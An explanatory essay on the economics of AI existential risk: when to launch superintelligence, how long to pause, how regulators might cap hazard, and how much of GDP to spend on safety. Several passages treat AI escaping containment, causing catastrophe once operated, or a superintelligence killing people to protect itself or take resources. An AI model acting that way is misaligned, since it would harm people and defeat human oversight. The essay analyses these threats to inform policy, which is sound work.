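Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the work that comes before the pause. If the system would normally take five years to build and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to skip those five years and still pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk starts at 80 percent, the planner should take the five years and then pause for another two.

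This advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, and nobody has measured how large it would be. A planner who hurried to finish the system and then found it no easier to make safe would have given up years of useful research.

Testing can partly protect against that mistake. In another version, the planner doesn't know how risky the system is and runs a new safety test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. The planner gains in both cases, but only because the launch decision depends on the test results.

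### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In the discussion below Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit argued that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that counting years of life leaves these wishes out. Another critic said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

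Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out. He said that caring about one's children favors a later launch, while caring about one's parents favors an earlier one. He added that governments act more as if they were serving their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that practically any politician would consider worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive stayed happy.

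The conclusion that people should often launch at once holds only if they would give up almost nothing for future generations. One reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. People's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years.

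Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The arithmetic is then the same for a deal with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a deal in which 97 percent of people die for certain and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could have children and rebuild. The reader concluded that people who reject the second deal should reject the first too.

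Bostrom answered that the 97 percent threshold is only a test of whether a launch raises life expectancy, and that later versions of the model take more into account. There may also be a moral difference between killing a random group of people and letting technology advance. Making it certain that some people will die also produces very unequal outcomes, which many people consider bad in itself, even if everyone faced the same odds beforehand.

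These replies give reasons to treat the two deals differently, but the model includes none of them. The reader also pointed out that the problem remains at lower risks. If a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's planner launches when the risk reaches 32 percent. Few people would support a plan that was certain to kill a third of humanity, however long the others lived.

A third dispute is about life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. One critic complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that weaker AI might speed it up, which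 would be another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

The doubt about slow progress applies to both sides of the comparison. A treatment for aging would need long trials whether people or a superintelligence discovered it. If trials are the main obstacle, superintelligence offers less than 1,400 years to people who are already old. Otherwise, ordinary research with better AI tools might also succeed, and fewer people would die because of a delay.

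Unequal access would lower the thresholds much further. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.001 percent.

### Limiting both danger and delay

A regulator is unlikely to know the best launch date, but it can set limits in advance. The AI Futures Project considers a pause, a monthly cap on risk, and a delay of, for example, nine months before companies can use their newest models for AI research. It also considers reserving minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. Gan reports its example shares as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.

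Gan asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly danger below a ceiling without delaying AI so long that a rival country overtakes. The answer depends on how productive safety research is. Nobody knows this, so Gan builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgments. It starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of permanently losing control of AI. The leading country can delay for about a year, because a rival would need that long to catch up if the leader stopped.

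The scenario caps the combined hazard from three companies at about 0.05 a month. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17. The company has at most 30 months, including the original 18 and a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can both keep the hazard under the cap and limit the delay to a year.

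One way the company can keep them is to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

This plan cuts the risk from 75 to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as assumed, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Under another plan, which spends seven and a half months on safety research alone, they lose 4.1 percent of that value. That plan also leaves a risk of 8 percent, but it keeps the risk below the ceiling only if safety research is at least as productive as assumed.

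Lowering the risk from 75 to 8 percent would seem well worth giving up 13 percent of services, but the scenario can't show that a pause would work this well. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict safety rules could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, so someone who doubts that judgment has no reason to accept the 8 percent.

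The ceiling by itself also gives little protection. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plans have a much lower chance because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

Some rules could make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from operating a powerful system, and it grows the longer the system is in use. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development only prolongs the use of each dangerous system. The minimum shares of computing power would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and delaying the use of new systems for research would raise it by 16.8 points.

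### Whether to pause early or late

Gan's main scenario favors an early pause, while Bostrom advises a late one. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. No later pause of that length lowers it further. Three-quarters of the danger arrives in the last three months, so early research protects against nearly all of it. Pausing after about month 17 raises the risk, because the company would be holding a very dangerous model and little danger would be left to prevent.

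Bostrom's advice assumes that stronger models make safety research more productive. When Gan assumes that this productivity triples over the period and that half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later models, the best time to pause moves to just after month nine. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. In this scenario, pausing in the last weeks can be worse than not pausing at all.

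The main difference between the two models is whether a finished system is dangerous before its launch. In Bostrom's main model, AI causes harm only if a launch goes wrong, so researchers can safely study the system for a year. In Gan's, a system can escape or do damage as soon as people operate it. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can securely contain a powerful system. Otherwise, they need to do most of the safety work before they build it.

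### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 20 percent chance of causing irreversible harm worth 300. Launching now has an expected value of 80 − 60, or 20. If waiting a year reduces the benefits to 95 but reveals whether the technology is safe, people can launch it only if it is, and the expected value rises to 80 percent of 95, or 76.

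Waiting helps only if people can learn about the danger without using the technology. If they can't, a year's delay lowers the expected value to 16. A trial at a tenth of full scale would then be much better. It would cause a tenth of the harm if the technology is dangerous, and if it shows within the year whether the technology is dangerous, the expected value is about 70. But a trial helps only if the danger can be detected at a small scale.

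In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the risks as time passes, which supports gradual adoption. Joshua Gans (2025) studied learning from use, which can justify adopting AI sooner so that problems come to light. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where an AI company can scale a technology up but never back down.

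They find that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new evidence arrives. Among the rules they consider, this one gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or learns. The company in the model gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it is never too cautious from society's point of view. If it goes slower than the limit, it probably has information that would make society want to slow down too, so the regulator doesn't need to intervene below the limit.

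Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning from use and reached a different rule, a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. A regulator would have no reason to abandon the speed limit later, so people can believe it will last. But the regulator still has to choose the limit by comparing expected benefits and harms, which requires the same disputed probabilities as any other assessment. The model also has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it.

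### Faster growth as a way through danger

The case for delay is weaker if the world is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that most models treat a world without new technology as perfectly safe. If people already have technologies that could destroy civilization, stopping progress would leave that danger in place indefinitely. Faster progress could bring protective technologies sooner. It would also make people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety.

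Suppose humanity has to pass through a technological period that carries a 0.5 percent risk each year. If the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is 39 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk is 22 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth both increases consumption and reduces risk.

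The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from living with existing technology. If doubling the speed of progress also doubles the annual hazard, the total risk stays at 39 percent. If it quadruples the annual hazard, perhaps because safety work can't keep up, the total rises to 63 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, made their claim about speeding up all technology equally. Their argument is weaker for speeding up AI alone, which could bring new dangers sooner without also speeding up the defenses.

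The stopping rule can include such background dangers. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes, compared the background risk of catastrophe with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. For people alive today, an extra 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes would matter little compared with an ordinary death rate of 0.76 percent. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, that 0.1 percent is the only reason not to wait. If the launch risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, such a person would wait about 29 years and launch at a risk of about 1 percent.

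### Rivals who do not wait

A country or company that waits may let a rival launch first. Suppose the leader could launch today at a risk of 20 percent or in a year at 18 percent, and that a rival who overtook it would launch at 30 percent. Waiting then lowers the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in six. If both agreed to wait, both could launch more safely, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

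Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leader voluntarily uses up part of its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, although it thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A pause of 16 months would therefore need an agreement between rivals, even if Bostrom's multiphase model is right.

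Government action could make longer pauses possible, but Bostrom lists many ways it might backfire. A national pause could push development into other countries or into secret military programs. It could become permanent, or leave so much unused computing power that progress is dangerously fast when the pause ends. One critic replied that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also restrict chips and research on better algorithms. That is a fair answer to the worry about unused computing power, but the added restrictions would make a pause harder to negotiate and enforce.

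Growing computing power can also help. In Gan's scenario, a company that paused for a year at the start would have more computing power afterwards, so it would pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The risk of catastrophe would fall by almost five percentage points, even if the company's safety research achieved nothing. This assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger of each month of development. If the danger rises more steeply, the faster development after the pause could make pausing worse than not pausing.

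For a shorter delay, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the two countries use their existing AI talks to write joint guidelines and develop ways to verify compliance. In the example of the leader and its rival, verification would be worth paying for if it reduced the chance of being overtaken to below one in six.

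## How much to spend on reducing the risk

Countries that can't agree to wait can still pay for safety research while development continues. In a 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, so faster growth and longer lives are part of the baseline and the only benefit of the spending is the risk it removes. Whether to launch is a separate question, because a 4 percent risk might be low enough to justify launching and still be well worth paying to reduce.

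### The simple sum and the Covid comparison

Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 a person. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over those years. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published version of the paper, puts the payment at about 5 percent of GDP a year. People should pay at most that much to remove the whole risk. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

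Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people and governments cut back economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade.

The comparison is loose because the 0.3 percent died despite the response, and the figure doesn't show how many deaths the response prevented. If it prevented as many deaths as occurred, Americans gave up about $1.1 million for each life saved, far less than $10 million. Jones also doubts that 4 percent was the right amount. In a 2020 paper, Hall, Jones and Klenow used an early estimate of 0.44 percent mortality to calculate that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28 percent of a year's GDP.

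### The spending rule

In Jones's model, people have an income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest, c. They then face a one-off risk of extinction, δ(x), which falls as they spend more. If they survive, the rest of their lives is worth βV today, where β discounts the future. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in survival:

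u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent and suggests that η is at least 0.01. At 0.01, spending 1 percent more would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent, and the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

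For the whole country, a 1 percent risk of extinction is an expected loss of $34 trillion. One percent of that loss is $340 billion, or 1.8 percent of a single year's consumption. Spending $340 billion over ten years would take about 0.1 percent of GDP a year.

### Jones's calibrated results

Since effectiveness changes as spending rises, Jones also assumes a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

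Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The parameter α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The curvature of utility is 2, and future generations are given no weight.

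With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for a decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

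The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test for this multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3, and people should spend nothing if it is below 1, as it would be if the initial risk were 0.1 percent or if spending were a fifth as effective.

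### A decade of spending at the price of a year

The baseline result fails a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the working paper and in Jones's slides from August 2025. The calculation counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of lost consumption. The simple sum avoids this mistake because it divides the $100,000 among the years in which people pay it. The test for zero spending should not include the factor of 10, and without it the product falls from 3 to 0.3.

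The right-hand column of the table charges for all ten years and keeps Jones's other inputs unchanged.

| Case | Jones's result (share of GDP a year) | With all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |

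With the same correction, optimal spending is zero in roughly five out of six simulations. This shows that spending is very unproductive in Jones's baseline, where the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, not that safety spending is a waste. Spending becomes worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4 percent, or if each dollar removes at least 2.4 times as much risk as Jones assumes. At a risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year, although that survey question had no ten-year limit.

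### How much risk a dollar removes

How much to spend depends mainly on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which is the input people know least about. Jones assumes a baseline of 50 percent, roughly the middle of a range from 0 to 99 percent.

The available evidence consists of judgments. AI Impacts' 2016 estimates of the cost of lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percent differed by a factor of more than 3,000. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected sensible measures to roughly halve some risks, but nobody specified the measures or what they would cost. Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research also comes from a forecasting group's opinion.

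The table shows how effective spending would have to be to break even. It values 340 million lives at $10 million each, without discounting. The last column uses Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness.

| Total spending | Cut in risk needed to break even | Cut in risk on Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 8.9 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 89,000 |
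| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP for ten years) | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 3,000 |
| $49 trillion (15.8% of GDP for ten years) | 1 in 69 | 1 in 300 |

The spending in the last row could never break even against a 1 percent risk, because it would have to remove more than the entire risk. But in his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. It would pay for itself by removing one part in 340 of a 1 percent risk.

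Jones's formula is probably also wrong about how returns change with the size of the budget. It implies that the 300th billion dollars would do 99 percent as much good as the first. In most research, funders can pick the best projects first, and the supply of trained people is limited. So the first few billion dollars might do far more good than the baseline suggests, and a sudden jump to $310 billion a year might do less.

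Lashkari notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that economists could define the cost of fighting Covid fairly well, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Most of the measures in a well-known list of proposals would also affect AI development. If a safety test delays a model by six months, the lost output should be counted as a cost, even though it would not appear in any safety budget.

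### What people spend now

Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). One percent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

Figures for actual spending are poor, partly because much safety work is hard to separate from product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, estimates that justified spending is more than a thousand times actual spending. The post's lower target is $290 billion a year, which implies that actual spending is less than $290 million. This is only a rough guide, because the post is anonymous and was prepared with AI. But even $3 billion would be just 0.01 percent of GDP, and doubling that for a year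 would need to lower the risk by about one in a million to break even.

For comparison, Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, and investment in AI at about 1 percent when the slides were written. Jones's suggestions include a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. If AI investment were still 1 percent of GDP, raising $100 billion would require a tax equal to about a third of that investment. A tax that heavy would also slow AI, so part of its effect on risk would come from delay.

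*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* argues that countries' existing choices imply they should give up at least a few percent of GDP to reduce the danger, but past spending on asteroid defense suggests otherwise. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) estimates that an asteroid has about a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it. The American program, which deflected a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test, may have halved that risk. Over ten years this would save an expected 4,080 American lives for about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones values each life at $7.5 million, for people who are ten years older when the danger arrives.

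People often pay less for something than it is worth to them, so a low price per life doesn't by itself show that the public puts a low value on those lives. Chevalier's conclusion holds only if more money would have bought further safety at the same price, which would mean Congress passed up a very good deal. She considers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find small probabilities hard to judge. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 poll 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority. AI risk is even harder for voters to judge, because its probability is disputed. Chevalier observed in September 2025 that the 2026 budgets maintained spending on asteroid defense but cut spending on AI risk.

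Countries also have a reason to let others pay for safety research. When a government buys vaccines, it can give them to its own citizens first, but research that prevents human extinction protects everyone. If the value of a life is proportional to income, Americans would receive only about a quarter of the worldwide benefit. A US government that counted only its own citizens would therefore spend less than would be best for the world, and a small country might spend nothing. Chevalier adds that if the United States slowed its own AI development, poorer countries eager for the economic gains might take more risks.

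AI companies face a similar problem. Jones describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company believes that it is at least safer than its rivals and that stopping alone would achieve little, so they all continue, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down.

### The case without future generations

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments doing much more to prevent catastrophes. Many other arguments for preventing them depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that democratic governments can't use this reasoning to guide policy, because it implies that people should accept even extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

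The break-even table supports their argument for the smaller budgets, since it counts only Americans alive today. The argument does require some measures to be more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. With the baseline's returns and a 1 percent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero if only people now alive count, and 2.7 percent of GDP a year if one future generation is included.

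The economist Justin Wolfers brought the question to a wider audience in September 2026 with a newsletter article, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* His follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), addresses the worry that safety rules could ruin investors' huge bet on AI. He replies that the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses from AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. He concludes that Americans should become "a little more comfortable with losing that bet".

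Valuing 340 million lives at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion. But the expected benefit of a rule is only that amount multiplied by how much the rule lowers the probability of extinction. Giving up $2 trillion would break even if it lowered that probability by about 0.06 percentage points, and would be a pure loss if it left the risk unchanged. Investors' losses are also a poor measure of what society would lose. Some of the money has already gone into data centers that would remain useful, and the larger loss might be the growth and medical progress people would miss out on.

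### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that superintelligent AI would want to kill everyone. The argument he criticizes is that it would do so because people threatened its existence. Gans replies that people refuse to slow AI down because it is so valuable to them, so they wouldn't want to destroy it either. A superintelligence would then have nothing to fear from them as long as it stayed useful.

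This argument concerns the size of the risk rather than the spending rule, and it covers only one reason an AI might harm people. Another is to take resources they are using. Companies also already retire popular models when they have better ones, so the value of AI in general does not protect any particular system. Gans accepts that malicious people could use AI to do great harm before superintelligence arrives, and wants more attention paid to that danger. Jones also includes it in the risk he considers. If such people accounted for half of a 1 percent risk, accepting Gans's argument in full would only halve the value of removing the risk.

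Gans's more practical objection is that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, which people won't do. This is too strong, because companies can pay for safety research and better security without slowing down, though nobody has shown how much this would lower the chance of extinction. If Gans is right, the cost of safety is mostly the cost of delay. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, a one-year delay would cost $1.2 trillion in 2030, between 3 and 4 percent of GDP, which is close to what the United States lost to Covid. To cover that year's loss alone, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.035 percentage points.

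## Small chances of extreme loss, and people not yet born

Analysts calculate the break-even figures for safety spending by multiplying a change in probability by the size of a loss. Better forecasts of growth or lifespans would improve these calculations, but analysts would still have to decide how to treat a loss with no clear upper limit and how to count people who may never exist.

### How uncertainty can make an expected loss infinite

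Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the expected loss from a danger can be unlimited even when its worst outcomes are extremely unlikely. This result, which economists call the dismal theorem, depends on people having to estimate the chance of disaster from limited experience, and on each further loss hurting more as people get poorer. The paper is about climate change, but Weitzman's list of comparable dangers includes "runaway computer systems".

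Suppose that changes in living standards follow a bell curve. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a result more than three standard deviations below the average then has only a 0.13 percent chance of occurring. The standard deviation measures how widely results usually spread, and this figure assumes the analyst knows it. If the analyst has to estimate it from five observations, the true spread may be much larger than the estimate, and the chance of such a bad result rises to 1.5 percent. For a result six standard deviations below the average, the chance rises from one in a billion to about one in 1,100. Economists call such a distribution fat-tailed because extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve.

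If γ is 2, each halving of consumption doubles the harm. The expected loss stays finite only if each further halving is less than half as likely as the one before. With five observations, that condition eventually fails. A fall of 101 halvings would be about 95 percent as likely as a fall of 100, and even with fifty observations it would be 61 percent as likely. Each further halving therefore adds more to the expected loss than the last, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's proof uses the value of an extra dollar in the future instead of total harm, but it works the same way.

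The theorem is most worrying for dangers that people have little experience of. Weitzman was less concerned about asteroids than about climate change, since astronomers have a good idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. AI is closer to the climate case, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

### Capping the value of survival

After a hundred halvings, people would have less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of today's consumption. They would have died long before that, so the infinite loss comes from a part of the formula that doesn't describe any real situation. Nordhaus makes this objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰, but people don't behave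 that way.

Nordhaus also doubts that real disasters are fat-tailed enough. He studied ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of cases, but larger falls were so much rarer that γ would have to be at least 4 to make the result infinite. For falls of more than 70 percent, he estimated that threshold at about 3.4, with a wide margin of error. This evidence applies poorly to AI, because every country in the data still had survivors.

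Like Parson, Nordhaus points out that a danger no policy can reduce should not affect the choice of policy. This holds even when the expected loss is infinite.

Rare outcomes can matter a great deal even when the loss is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected harm from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

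Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He derives this minimum from λ, the value of survival as a multiple of a person's consumption. When γ is 2, people would give up at most a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to avoid a probability q of death.

| Value of survival (λ) | Share given up to avoid a 0.5% risk | Share given up to avoid a 0.01% risk |
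|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

Weitzman thinks 100 is roughly right for an individual life, but that the survival of civilization may be worth far more. The cap replaces an infinite number with a poorly known one. Jones's models already have a cap, because they set the utility of death to zero and value a life at about 180 years of consumption. The tiny risk cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)* came from a much higher cap. All these caps assume that no outcome is worse than death.

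### Several catastrophes at once

A government that pays to reduce AI risk may also want to prevent pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it cannot judge such large projects one at a time. In their example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. People would give up 40 percent to prevent either one, so each project passes its own cost-benefit test, but they should carry out only one.

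The table shows why, with γ at 2. The harm in each period is 1 divided by consumption, so a lower total is better.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

Paying for one project makes people poorer, so paying for another hurts more. They would give up 60 percent of their consumption, not 80 percent, to prevent both catastrophes. Once they have paid for one project, preventing the other catastrophe is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, less than its 35 percent cost.

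Choosing the best project first and then considering the rest can also be a mistake. Suppose preventing one catastrophe is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent, while preventing each of two others is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. Preventing the first is the best single choice, but people do better by preventing the other two and accepting the risk of the first. Small projects that are each worth doing may also not all be worth doing together. If a country faces a long list of dangers, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, it should prevent only 17 of them.

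When γ is 1, the ordinary test works again. Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven dangers, which did not include AI. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* lists them as viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. A safety budget of $100 billion is small enough to judge on its own, but a plan to spend several percent of GDP is too large for that.

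Extinction also differs from a fall in consumption because eliminating one extinction risk makes eliminating another more valuable. Suppose AI and pandemics each carry an independent 20 percent risk of extinction. Eliminating the pandemic risk raises the chance of survival from 64 to 80 percent if the AI risk remains, but from 80 to 100 percent if the AI risk is already gone. Projects to reduce the two risks still compete for the same money.

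### Discounting the distant future

Economists usually derive a long-run discount rate from the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which people mark down a benefit merely because it comes later. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent. Over a century, small differences in the rate have huge effects.

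| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

The formula includes the growth term because an extra dollar matters less to someone richer. Pure time preference would mark down a harm even if its victims were as poor as people today, which many philosophers consider unfair. According to Weitzman, the *Stern Review* (2007), a British report on climate change, set ρ at about zero and γ at 1. With 2 percent growth, that gives a discount rate of about 2 percent.

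One defense of time preference is that people may not survive to enjoy a later benefit. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that, on this reasoning, a selfish person's discount rate is their own death rate plus the risk of human extinction. A family of constant size discounts only for the extinction risk, because children replace the people who die. If both risks are 1 percent a year, the selfish person discounts at about 2 percent and the family at 1 percent.

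Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognize a higher extinction risk become less willing to invest in preventing it. That makes sense for a measure that would remove only a small part of the risk, because the remaining risk is still a reason to discount the future. But a measure that removed most of the risk would also remove most of that reason, so an analyst should use one discount rate for the future with the measure and a higher one for the future without it.

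### Why fast AI growth raises the discount rate

If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the same Ramsey formula would give a discount rate of 21 percent. A dollar of damage ten years from now would count as 15 cents instead of 61. A forecast of explosive growth therefore makes most later financial losses look trivial, including those AI causes.

Financial markets may show a similar effect. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to be dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) questions the link, citing older research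 in which it looks weak.

Rates can also rise for simpler reasons. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that spending on data centers is putting upward pressure on them, although weaker investment in housing offsets this for now. An analyst therefore can't tell from a high interest rate whether investors expect great wealth, extinction or more construction.

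A fuller version of the Ramsey formula subtracts γ²s²/2, where s is the standard deviation of growth, because people value insurance against a bad outcome. If γ is 2 and s is 10 percentage points, this lowers the discount rate by 2 percentage points. The term has no upper limit when nobody knows how large s might be, which produces the dismal theorem.

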